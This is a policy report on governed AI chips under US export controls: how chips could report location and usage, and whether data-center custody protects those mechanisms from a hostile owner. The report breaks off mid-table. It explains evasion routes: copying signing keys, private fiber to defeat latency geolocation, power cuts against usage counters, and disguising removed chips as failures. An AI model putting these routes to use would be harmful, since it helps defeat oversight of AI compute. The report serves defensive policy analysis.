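# Data-center custody and hostile owners of exported AI chips

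## Governed AI chips, the people who hold them, and what custody means

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. Server makers mount the chips, commonly eight to a machine, next to ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. Data centers stack the servers in racks and cable the racks together into clusters. Nvidia also sells whole racks of 72 chips that work as a single machine. The developers of the largest models train on clusters of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). High-end AI chips still made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at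 them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

The United States restricts exports of these chips because more computing power tends to yield more capable models, and American officials do not want rival states to use those models for military or surveillance work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has published much of the policy work on the subject. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Tim Fist and others, lists cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance as the main worries. Chips are also easier to withhold than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because chips have to be physically shipped and cannot simply be copied across borders.

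The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, imposed broad limits on sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere if the buyer was headquartered in China or another prohibited country.

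An export license covers the sale of a chip and gives less control after the chip is delivered. CNAS noted in 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export. Diversion, which means moving exported chips to a place or user that the rules forbid, is common. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number of chips diverted in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

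### What a governed chip does

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of a chip, or of the server around it, that reports, limits or blocks certain uses. A governed chip is a chip with an HEM. The proposals that matter most for exports would have the chip report its location, report its use, or stop working when it lacks permission.

A chip reports its location by exchanging short messages, called pings, with a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 150*t* kilometers. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers of Singapore and therefore outside China. The holder can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. However, this method locates only the chip's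 private key, a secret number the chip uses to sign its replies. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who reads the key out of one chip can load it onto another. The second chip can then reply from the approved location while the owner moves the first one elsewhere.

To report its use, a chip needs meters that count something a heavy workload cannot avoid, such as clock cycles or data sent to memory, and a protected component that signs the totals. Engineers call the signing step remote attestation, and the signed statement lets a distant party check what the chip is and what software it runs. The protected component may be a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as the one already in Nvidia's H100. A TEE is an area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine.

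Stopping a chip that lacks permission requires a different kind of license from the export license. This one is a small signed file that allows one particular chip a set amount of work. Once the chip has used up the allowance, it slows down or shuts off until the holder obtains another file. Intel already sells access to some chip functions in a similar way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each checking for permission separately, so that an attacker cannot defeat the check by disabling a single part.

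Congress has come close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism". *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. Under the committee text of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism could include periodic on-site audits as well as features of the chip, and the Commerce Department would choose among them.

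Industry has given conflicting answers on whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's staff had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both remarks concern whether a company could build the feature. It would be harder to build one that survives a holder who wants to get rid of it.

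### When the user is the attacker

Chip security has mostly meant protecting a chip's user from someone else, such as a thief who wants the data on it. When a chip is governed, the user may be the attacker. Cloud companies offer trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that customers can run software on rented machines without the company reading their data. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes the present generation of TEEs as relying on trust that whoever has physical access to the machine will not attack it. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers had reached much the same view of commercial chip security in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). They wrote that manufacturers do not typically design security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

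Engineers grade defenses against that attacker by what the defenses achieve. An attack on a tamper-evident part leaves marks that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but the part does not prevent the attack. A tamper-resistant part makes an attack fail or cost too much, at least for some attackers. Some designs also respond to tampering, for example by wiping the chip's keys when someone opens the enclosure. "Tamper-proof" would mean that no relevant attacker could succeed on any budget available to it, which is a research goal that no AI chip on sale meets. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months or as much as four years of work. Tamper-evidence can be achieved sooner than tamper-resistance, but it is useful only if someone inspects the chips.

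### Custody and the parties around a chip

Custody is physical possession of the chips together with control of the building, staff, power and network around them. A company can have custody without owning any chips. A single cluster may involve seven parties, although people discussing export controls often refer to "the customer" or "the end user" as though one party did everything.

A hypothetical cluster has 10,000 chips, in 1,250 servers of eight, in a country that is neither a close ally of the United States nor under embargo. A regional cloud company owns the servers, a separate firm runs the data center under contract, and customers rent computing time over the internet. In the table, "friend" and "adversary" describe how a party behaves toward the mechanism. CNAS calls anyone who tries to circumvent it an "adversary", including a company that isn't hostile to the United States and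 only wants to escape a regulation.

| Role | What the party controls | As a friend | As an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The chip's design, firmware and signing keys | Patches flaws and guards the keys | Leaves a hidden way round the mechanism |
| Server maker | Boards, enclosures and assembly | Seals each server and records its serial numbers | Alters parts before delivery |
| Owner | Title to the chips, and the decision to move or sell them | Reports every sale | Sells 2,000 chips and keeps them on the books |
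| Operator | Building, staff, power and network | Logs every opened server and admits inspectors | Gives a laboratory a week alone with the machines |
| Cloud customer | The software it runs on rented time | Runs what it declared | Rents on behalf of a barred company |
| Host government | Law, police and telecoms in the country | Lets foreign inspectors in | Turns them away, or seizes the building |
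| Exporting government | Export licenses and requests for inspection | Checks, and acts on what it finds | Abuses the mechanism to spy on a lawful user or shut it down |

The operator has custody of the chips, but the cloud company can give it orders and the host government can override both. The cloud customer has no physical access and can attack only through software, so it is a much weaker opponent than an operator with the same intentions. The makers had custody before delivery. That matters because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage as a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, since it would spread through a whole production run. The exporting government has no physical control of the chips and relies on paperwork, data from the chips, and any visits the others allow.

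American law already distinguishes between some of these parties. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, the need for a license can depend on which customer ends up with the computing power, wherever the data center is, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Maintenance also complicates custody. Chips fail regularly in a cluster of this size, and the operator's technicians must pull servers out of racks to replace modules. An open server is therefore not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, and a hostile operator can claim it was opened for repair.

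These parties can also work together or be the same company. If only the operator is dishonest, the owner has good reason to send auditors and read the logs. In the owner-as-attacker situation, the company that owns the chips also runs the cluster and is trying to defeat the chips' mechanism, so nobody in charge of the building has a reason to report it. If the host government also sides with the company, outsiders may not be allowed in.

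### Minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings

An adversary's effort matters as much as its place in the table. CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much the attacker will spend and how much it cares about being discovered, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme. The 10,000-chip cluster can illustrate all three.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very reluctant to risk discovery. Suppose the regional cloud company gets its revenue from local banks and universities. One of its engineers might try a published software trick to skip a tedious location check. But the company would not pay a laboratory to cut chips open, because discovery could end its supply of new chips.

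In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend a lot of money but still want to avoid being caught. Here the same company secretly trains models for a barred client. It pays specialists several million dollars to extract the keys from a few hundred chips, and has the servers resealed before the next audit.

An openly adversarial attacker will spend very heavily and does not care about being discovered. For example, the host government, in a dispute with Washington, might send soldiers into the data center, dismiss the staff and hand all 10,000 chips to a state laboratory.

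A little algebra shows why these settings call for different defenses. Let *G* be what the holder gains by defeating the mechanism on *n* chips, *F* the cost of working out an attack, *c* the cost of repeating it on each chip, *p* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss that follows discovery. An attack pays when

*G* > *F* + *nc* + *pL*.

A minimally adversarial holder has little to spend on *F* and a great deal to lose, so modest protection may be enough. A covert attacker can afford *F*, so deterrence depends heavily on *p*, which seals, registers and visits at short notice can raise. For an open attacker, *L* is close to zero, so the last term drops out and only the cost of the attack deters them.

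That cost depends heavily on *c*. Suppose an attack takes $20 million to develop. If repeating it costs $500 a chip, unlocking the whole cluster costs $25 million. At $20,000 a chip, the total is $220 million, and buying other chips on the black market may start to make sense. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is optimistic, arguing that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. This holds for attacks that need laboratory work on every chip, but a software flaw common to all of them, or a stolen signing key, would bring *c* close to zero.

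A holder's circumstances can also change. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator has a working life of around three years, which is long enough for a company to change owners or for two governments to fall out. An exporter who judges the buyer correctly at the time of sale may be wrong about who holds the chips two years later.

A data center's guards, cameras and locked cages protect chips and their mechanisms from thieves, and keep customers who rent time over the internet away from the hardware. But the operator hires the guards and keeps the camera footage, so a hostile operator can use the same arrangements to work on the chips in private.

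## The view that chips in audited data centers are safer than consumer devices

People have been breaking the locks on their own electronics for decades, and skeptics of governed chips expect owners to break these too. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who reviewed the first proposals, found them very similar in concept to DRM (digital rights management), the technical locks that publishers put on music, films and games. Defenders of governed chips answer that consoles and phones go to millions of strangers, who can each attack one in private, while AI accelerators go to a small number of large data centers where other people can watch them. They argue that this oversight partly makes up for the protection the chips can't yet provide on their own.

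### What happened to a console and a phone

A console maker wants its machine to run only software it has signed. Some owners want to run copied games or their own programs, and they have the machine at home for as long as they like. Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1. In April 2018 the hardware researcher Kate Temkin published a way to take control of the console at startup. The owner bridged two contacts in the slot for the right-hand controller to put the console into recovery mode, then sent it a malformed request over a USB cable.

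The flaw was in start-up code that Nvidia had written permanently into the chip, so Nintendo could not repair it with an update. It could only change consoles it had not yet built, and it had sold nearly 15 million by the end of 2017. Security engineers call this a class break, meaning that one successful attack then works easily on every device of the same design. Temkin's attack took skill to find, but anyone could repeat it with a cable, a bent piece of wire and free software.

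The iPhone has a better record. Apple introduced the Secure Enclave with the iPhone 5s in 2013, and the security blog Unmitigated Risk counts it as the first mass-market trusted execution environment (TEE). According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the component is isolated from the phone's main processor, has its own start-up code, encryption engine and protected memory, and should keep a user's data safe even if an attacker takes over the main operating system.

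In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX released checkm8, which exploited a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every iPhone from the 4s to the X. Anyone holding one of those phones could use it to load software that Apple had not approved, and Apple could not patch the flaw. But checkm8 did not by itself give the attacker the keys inside the Secure Enclave.

CNAS's January 2024 report reviews the track record of similar technology. Rohlf thought its examples were good but singled out one of them, the Secure Enclave, as the counterexample because it has largely held up to attack in recent years. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) called it "a highly reliable HEM". So a company can build a mechanism that survives for years in the hands of millions of private owners.

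A governed AI chip would be harder to protect, though. A phone's owner mostly wants the Secure Enclave to work because it protects their own data, but the owner of a governed chip may want to disable the mechanism. Rohlf also expects attackers to spend far more on defeating such a mechanism than people spend on unlocking iPhones. He concludes that the mechanism would have to be close to perfect, and that the cost of defeating it should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Defenders who want to rely on today's chips therefore need other protections as well.

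### What a data center adds

The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips occupies one building, and perhaps a few dozen people ever touch the servers. The Switch had millions of owners, and only one of them needed to find the flaw and publish it. Keeping chips at a few sites makes amateurs working in parallel much less likely to discover a flaw, and it gives an exporting government a short list of places to look. CNAS recommended putting these mechanisms mainly on data-center chips, with only limited versions on consumer graphics cards if those ever come under export controls.

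*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws a similar contrast. It argues that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years, given a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The consumer and data-center markets do overlap, however. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-center use.

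Large clusters are also hard to hide. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 1,250 servers in the example could draw 12.5 megawatts before cooling. Utilities already meter electricity at this scale, and infrared images can pick up the heat from an undeclared data center, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. If the owner moved 2,000 chips to a secret site, that site could draw up to 2.5 megawatts before cooling.

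Power readings are much less useful against tampering. A laboratory working on a single server would use less than a thousandth of the cluster's power, too little for a meter at the gate to detect. A high reading doesn't prove that anyone is training AI either, because climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power on large machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published figures on how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

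People can buy a game console for cash without giving a name, but the seller of a large cluster knows its customer, and the cloud company that runs the cluster can be required to know its own. Some researchers want computing providers to follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks, checking who owns a client company, who runs it and what it wants the machines for. These checks would make it harder for a barred company to rent computing time through a front, or for an attacker to buy chips anonymously to practice on.

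A customer can get around customer checks by splitting its work among several providers that do not share information. An executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Providers can also monitor how a job uses the machines. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, and it was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model. The customers in that test were not trying to disguise their work, and no one has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

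Serial numbers protect against an operator who has tampered with some chips and wants to show inspectors clean ones instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and that the operator then produce those particular chips, so the operator cannot select untampered ones to show. A registry that tracks the same numbers from manufacture to disposal also makes it harder to ruin chips unnoticed while learning how to attack them, since the operator would have to account for each one.

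An operator can claim that a missing chip broke down, so a registry would work better if operators had to return failed modules to the maker. The chips' ID numbers also have to be hard to copy. One candidate is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives an identity from tiny accidental differences between chips, but its security needs more work. Keeping the registry complete is easier, because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at advanced process nodes as of 2023.

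Guards, locked cages and access logs matter most against an employee or intruder who wants a short time with the hardware. TEEs encrypt a machine's memory, which protects it from someone who steals it to read later. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that Intel and AMD explicitly don't promise that their TEEs will stop active tampering. Researchers have placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and used it to extract the keys that sign attestations. To do that in a well-run data center, an attacker would need a badge, a reason to take a server offline, and time to work on it while on camera.

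Cloud companies also build some of this protection into the machines. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a tamper-resistant security chip that sits between a server's main processors and the memory holding their start-up code. The chip gives each machine an identity that is hard to fake, and custom circuit boards add protection against physical attack.

A locked server hall can also serve as a kind of protective enclosure, with the cooling and cabling already in place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that enclosing an individual AI accelerator is difficult because a great deal of heat has to get out and very fast connections have to pass through the wall. It also found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

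A contract can also give a chip maker's auditors access to a data center, and a government can make that access a condition of an export license, whereas Nintendo has no right to enter a customer's home. The committee text of the Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes conditions on the chips themselves, and suggests that BIS phase them in because some of the mechanisms need years of research. CNAS also wanted licenses to vary with the destination and the chip's security features.

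Audits hinder slow attacks the most, because an attacker who needs three weeks with a disassembled server must finish and convincingly reassemble it before the auditors arrive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* therefore recommends random, short-notice inspections, along with interviews and tips from staff. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no technical obstacle prevents inspections today, although they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, in which inspectors would cut up sample chips and continuously monitor the site for deception, are not yet feasible.

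Finally, the company that runs a data center could lose its business if it is caught cheating. Suppose the regional cloud company clears $50 million a year from its cluster, and discovery would end the business with two years left in the chips' working life. The company would lose $100 million. If cheating would bring in $20 million after the cost of the attack, it stops being profitable once the chance of discovery passes 20 percent. The owner of a Switch, by contrast, risks only a $300 console and has almost no chance of a visit. The threat of lost business discourages expensive, deliberate attacks, which guards and logs are least able to stop because management itself would order them.

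### The two settings side by side

The table compares a console in its owner's home with a chip in a data center that outsiders audit. For the data center, it assumes an honest operator and an attacker who is an employee or a customer.

| | Console at home | Chip in an audited data center |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone with the device | Unlimited, for years | None for a cloud customer; minutes or hours for a technician during a repair, with an entry in the log |
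| Witnesses | None, unless the owner invites them | Guards, colleagues and cameras every day; auditors on some days |
| Number of places to watch | Millions of homes | One building for 10,000 chips |
| Penalty if caught | Usually a ban from the maker's online service | Dismissal or prosecution for the employee; for the company, loss of customers, export licenses and future chips |

The most important difference is probably how much time an attacker can spend with the chip unobserved. Extracting a key takes preparation and repeated attempts, some of which destroy the chip. A hobbyist can try every evening for a year without anyone noticing, while a data center technician who takes the same server offline thirty times will have to explain why.

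### Aarne's verifiable data center

Most of these protections produce records that only the operator sees. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Onni Aarne, who co-wrote CNAS's January 2024 report, proposed turning these records into evidence, so that a data center's operator or user could make claims about its configuration and operation that third parties can check.

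Processors, AI chips and network chips already on sale can perform remote attestation. Aarne called the present arrangement a patchwork and proposed extending attestation to the whole data center. He would then add physical evidence from tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access and door controls whose records they could verify.

It helps to combine attestations with door logs, camera footage and the registry. Suppose a server stops sending attestations one night. The door log shows that a technician entered the hall ten minutes earlier, and the camera shows her replacing one of the eight modules. Forty minutes later the server comes back with seven identities the auditor already knows and a new one that matches a spare in the registry. An auditor in another country can compare these records without traveling.

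Suppose the technician carries the server to a back room for six hours. The auditor sees that eight chips sent no signal during that time and that the camera shows an empty slot. To hide the removal, the technician would have to forge consistent records from several separate devices. An honest repair and an attack both begin with an open server, but they should leave different records, which solves much of the problem that repairs create for auditors.

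The operator should not have to reveal its business in the process. For example, Aarne wanted an AI company to be able to prove that a model has a certain general architecture without handing over the model or all of its code. He thought customers and regulators would value such proofs, which gives companies a commercial reason to build the system. He also thought the system would make it safer to put AI systems in data centers abroad.

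An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and its software but not where the machine is, so a dishonest operator can run the work in a back room and still return a valid attestation. Rezabek and colleagues recently addressed this by requiring a second signed statement from a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in the server, under a certificate that the cloud provider issues for its own machines. Both the attestation and the TPM's statement include measurements of the software that ran at start-up, which a verifier can use to confirm that they came from the same machine. The group built a working version on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and reported only a modest loss of performance.

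That prototype covers ordinary processors, and AI chips are further behind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, the TEEs on AI accelerators could not yet protect a job spread over many chips, which is how companies train large models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a more ambitious design, in which a separate processor on each device makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Its designers expect that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

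Aarne said that the plan needed research and standards. Much of the technology exists in some form, but regulators cannot require it, and governments cannot make agreements about it, until someone specifies precisely what it must do.

### Who controls the building

The argument assumes that someone other than the attacker controls the building or can enter it. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data center as "a disinterested, mutually trusted third party", reasoning that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This is plausible for a large cloud company whose customers have no special relationship with it. The second signature in Rezabek and colleagues' scheme also depends on the provider being trustworthy, because the provider issues the certificate and could issue one for a machine in a laboratory.

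Aarne's cameras and door logs are less exposed, since outsiders could read them directly. But someone has to install the cameras, check that they cover every door, and come back when one fails. The electricity meter and the infrared image need less cooperation from the operator than the other measures, but they also provide less evidence of whether anyone has opened a chip. If the company that hires the guards wants the chips opened, outsiders have to rely on inspection visits, which require the consent of the company and its government.

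## The view that a hostile owner cancels the advantage of a data center

Suppose the company that owns the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical cluster also runs the data center and wants to get rid of the chips' mechanism. Skeptics argue that the data center then protects nothing the exporting government cares about, because the attacker controls the guards, locks and cameras. On this view, the chips are as exposed as a game console in its owner's home, and the attacker has much more money. If the skeptics are right, an official deciding on an export license should consider only how well the chips themselves resist tampering.

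### Who the guards work for

A data center's guards keep out anyone the operator has not approved. If management brings in a laboratory team at night, the guards let them in, but they would turn away an investigator from the exporting country who arrived without an appointment. The operator's staff also keep the door log, so they can leave out the laboratory team's visit or record it as a cooling repair.

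A hostile operator can assign a few technicians it trusts to the night shift and keep everyone else out of the room, but it can't be sure that nobody will notice or talk. A hobbyist working alone does not run that risk. The presence of other staff is probably the only ordinary protection of a data center that still works when the operator is hostile, and it helps little in a country that punishes people for informing a foreign government.

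The chips must send their reports over the operator's network, so the operator can block them and blame a fault, or say that the cluster is air-gapped (not connected to the internet). Honest AI companies have good reason to want an air gap, since it makes their models harder to steal, so missing reports prove nothing by themselves. O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between air gaps and location checks as an open problem. Blocking communication would disable chips that need renewed permission to keep working, but chips that only report would keep running.

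Control of the network also weakens some location checks. The rule of 150 kilometers per millisecond of round trip assumes signals travel at the speed of light. But internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits at busy junctions, so some methods assume a more realistic speed to get a tighter estimate. For example, a verifier might assume 50 kilometers of distance for each millisecond of round trip. An owner whose chips are 900 kilometers away could lease a private fiber line that covers 90 kilometers per millisecond. The reply would arrive after 10 milliseconds, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the chips are within 500 kilometers. O'Gara and colleagues describe this kind of attack and note that an internet provider could make it easier by colluding. The strict speed-of-light rule would still give a correct limit, but it would only place the chips within 1,500 kilometers.

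The operator also controls the electricity. Many tamper sensors are electronic, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a chip without power may be open to attack unless it has a battery or a capacitor, a part that stores a little charge. Usage counters have a similar weakness. Memory that keeps its contents without power is slow and wears out, so a counter might save its total only once an hour and rely on a capacitor to save the rest if the power fails. An operator who can remove the capacitor could cut the power after 59 minutes and leave that work unrecorded.

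Finally, inspectors can visit only when the operator agrees, and a state that sides with the owner may refuse them altogether. Between visits, the building hides any tampering from outsiders. In one respect a data center suits an attacker even better than a home, because crates of electronics arrive every week and a delivery of test equipment would not stand out.

### Money, spare chips and broken ones

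Rohlf expects heavy spending on these attacks because a state that defeats the mechanism on its AI chips escapes an export control regime, whereas someone who unlocks an iPhone only gets to install unapproved software. He therefore advises designers to assume that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw in the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers and governments would have strong motives to tamper, since evading the rules in secret could bring large economic or military advantages. They also think that these mechanisms might be most valuable where legal remedies cannot be trusted. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the data center for security, because a country whose courts would punish a cheating operator has less need of the mechanism.

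According to Rohlf, a state would probably extract the mechanism's firmware and search it for flaws, and scrambling the code would not guarantee its safety. The state would also try to break into the company that wrote the firmware and into the engineers' own devices. Stealing source code this way requires no access to the exported chips, so even an honest data center would not prevent it. If the attackers need the hardware, Rohlf thinks a state that can acquire large quantities of it can usually carry out physical attacks.

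A large owner already has chips to experiment on, while a hobbyist has to pay for each device he ruins while working out an attack. A data center can also write ruined chips off as ordinary breakdowns. O'Gara and colleagues note that the failure rate of AI chips in large clusters is not negligible.

The owner could hide the removal of some healthy chips among ordinary failures. If an average of 5 percent of the 10,000 chips fail each year, and the failures are independent, the yearly count has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22, the square root of 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95. A year with 540 failures would not look very strange, so the owner could report 40 healthy chips as broken and send them to a laboratory. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, those chips would cost $1.2 million, or 0.4 percent of the price of the fleet. In practice, false reports would be even harder to detect, because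 heat, handling and differences between production batches all change the failure rate, and the auditor does not know the true figure.

The registry rule that broken modules go back to the maker would help, but the owner could burn out a module after the laboratory had finished with it. The maker would then have to tell a staged electrical fault from a real one.

False alarms give the owner another excuse. If each chip's tamper sensor went off by mistake once in 10,000 days, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about one false alarm a day, and the owner could pass off a real alarm as one of them. Honest customers would complain about interrupted training runs, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip makers will have to show that such sensors are highly reliable before anyone adopts them. The maker may be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which would also help an attacker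 avoid detection.

The owner also has time, and decides when to install updates. Rohlf warns that fixing a flaw will be harder than with ordinary software because the adversary holds the mechanism. Nintendo had no way to repair the Switch, but a hostile data center owner could keep even a repairable flaw by refusing the repair. The chip maker could give new usage licenses only to chips with the fix installed, but that would not stop an owner who has already broken the license check.

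### Why cloud security does not carry over

Many proposals for governed chips would build on confidential computing, the cloud industry's name for running a customer's software inside a TEE. A system meant to keep out the operator may seem likely to work against a hostile owner too.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the system works on two generations of Nvidia's AI chips. The customer's data stay encrypted in the memory shared by the main processor and the AI chip, and the AI chip decrypts them only inside its own protected storage. A key fused into the chip proves its identity, and the chip will start only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. An administrator with full control of the host software therefore sees encrypted data. Newer equipment can also encrypt the link between the processor and the AI chip, which protects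 against someone tapping it.

Confidential computing treats the operator as a possible attacker, but mainly as one who attacks through software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, lists a cloud administrator with complete control of the system software among the threats that the design defends against. It lists opening the chip's package and probing the memory inside as out of scope, partly because doing so destroys the hardware. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud employee, who would have to explain a ruined chip to a manager, but losing chips would not deter an owner who has set aside 40 of them to destroy.

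The same notes put denial of service out of scope because the host machine can always crash the system. A cloud customer whose job keeps crashing can move it to another company, but an exporting government waiting for a usage report can't get it elsewhere, and a hostile operator may want the system to crash.

Cloud security also relies on the operator to protect the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as the usual ways to physically secure machines in a data center, and say confidential computing adds checks on the hardware and firmware. Google Cloud designs its own security hardware partly to protect its machines physically. NIST, the US standards agency, treats the physical platform as the first layer of protection, and the controls above it depend on that layer. A hostile owner controls that first layer. NVIDIA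 acknowledges that physical attacks "can still happen" even when a cloud company separates its customers' software with virtual machines.

The incentives also differ. A cloud customer pays for confidential computing to protect its own data, and the operator wants to keep the customer. With governed chips, a government in another country needs the accurate report, and nobody at the data center loses anything if the report is false.

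*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, examined the attacks that such mechanisms might face and possible countermeasures. Samar Ansari, the engineer who wrote *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes its conclusion that Nvidia's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor that Nvidia sells as an AI chip.) The protections were meant for cloud companies that rent out shared machines, and they are harder to get around as a result but not impossible. The RAND group wanted more research on whether a mechanism could stay secure in an adversary's possession. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper and helped to develop the idea of these mechanisms,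 has also called in a post of his own for people to temper their enthusiasm about them.

The RAND paper appeared in January 2024, and Nvidia has improved its chips since then, for instance with the encrypted links. But O'Gara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about TEEs a year later. They wrote that the physical security of today's devices does not address "untrusted hardware operators or inspection-free operation". They want researchers to test the existing components again before anyone builds a governance system on them. If these components enforced export rules, they would attract more attackers than they do now, and a successful attack could do much more harm.

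Some existing parts of AI chips were not designed to resist tampering by the user. Performance counters, for example, record operations and data transfers so that programmers can find out why their software is slow, and the user can reset them. They would be the cheapest basis for a usage meter and, in Ansari's judgment, the weakest against an adversary.

Outsiders also know less than they need to about how Nvidia's protections work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the system together from scattered and incomplete information. It examines the one part whose code is public and offers reasoned speculation about some of the others. The weaknesses it identifies were reported to Nvidia. A hostile owner could do the same research with thousands of chips to practice on and would keep the results to itself.

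### What custody leaves unchanged

This shows that custody by a hostile owner gives a chip almost no protection, but not that every chip in the building will be compromised. In the inequality for when an attack is worthwhile, a hostile owner can reduce *p*, the chance of discovery, toward zero. But *c*, the cost of repeating the attack on each chip, depends mostly on how the chip is made.

In Rohlf's examples, an attacker who finds a memory flaw shared by every mechanism can use it everywhere with almost no extra effort. If each chip instead derives its own key from tiny manufacturing variations, the attacker may have to extract the keys one at a time with special equipment. Both sets of chips could sit in the same hostile building with the same corrupt guards, and only one might be worth attacking. Owners of the console and the phone also had complete custody for years, but the phone's Secure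 Enclave held up much better than the Switch.

Rohlf also argues that the controls give no protection unless every chip powerful enough to fall under them has a mechanism, because an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power it wants. This is a problem for the policy, as Rohlf says, but it also limits how well each chip has to be protected. Once unlocking a chip with the mechanism costs more than smuggling one without it, further protection adds little, at least until the chips without it run out.

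O'Gara and colleagues suggest that varied chip designs, and new generations that each fix the flaws of the last, could limit the damage from a successful attack. An attack on one design would affect only a fraction of all chips, and attackers would have to start again every few years. Variety helps little when a large owner has only one model of chip, and new generations help only if the owner needs to buy them.

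However, a high cost per chip gives little protection to mechanisms that fail once an attacker has broken a few chips. For example, a rule might let chips communicate at high speed only within groups of 256, so that nobody can join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. The hypothetical owner's 10,000 chips would form about 40 such groups. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips might act as bridges, carrying averaged gradients (the corrections that a model learns from) between groups that are supposed to be separate. If two bridges per group were enough, the owner would need to break only 80 chips. At $20,000 each, that would cost $1.6 million plus the cost of developing the attack, while breaking every chip would cost $200 million.

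### Ansari's three tiers of attacker

Ansari replies to the skeptics by sorting attackers into three tiers with different abilities, and objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. A protection that fails against one tier may be good enough against another.

| Attacker | Attacks that Ansari expects | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding license costs or reporting rules | Mostly through software: altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the license check | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
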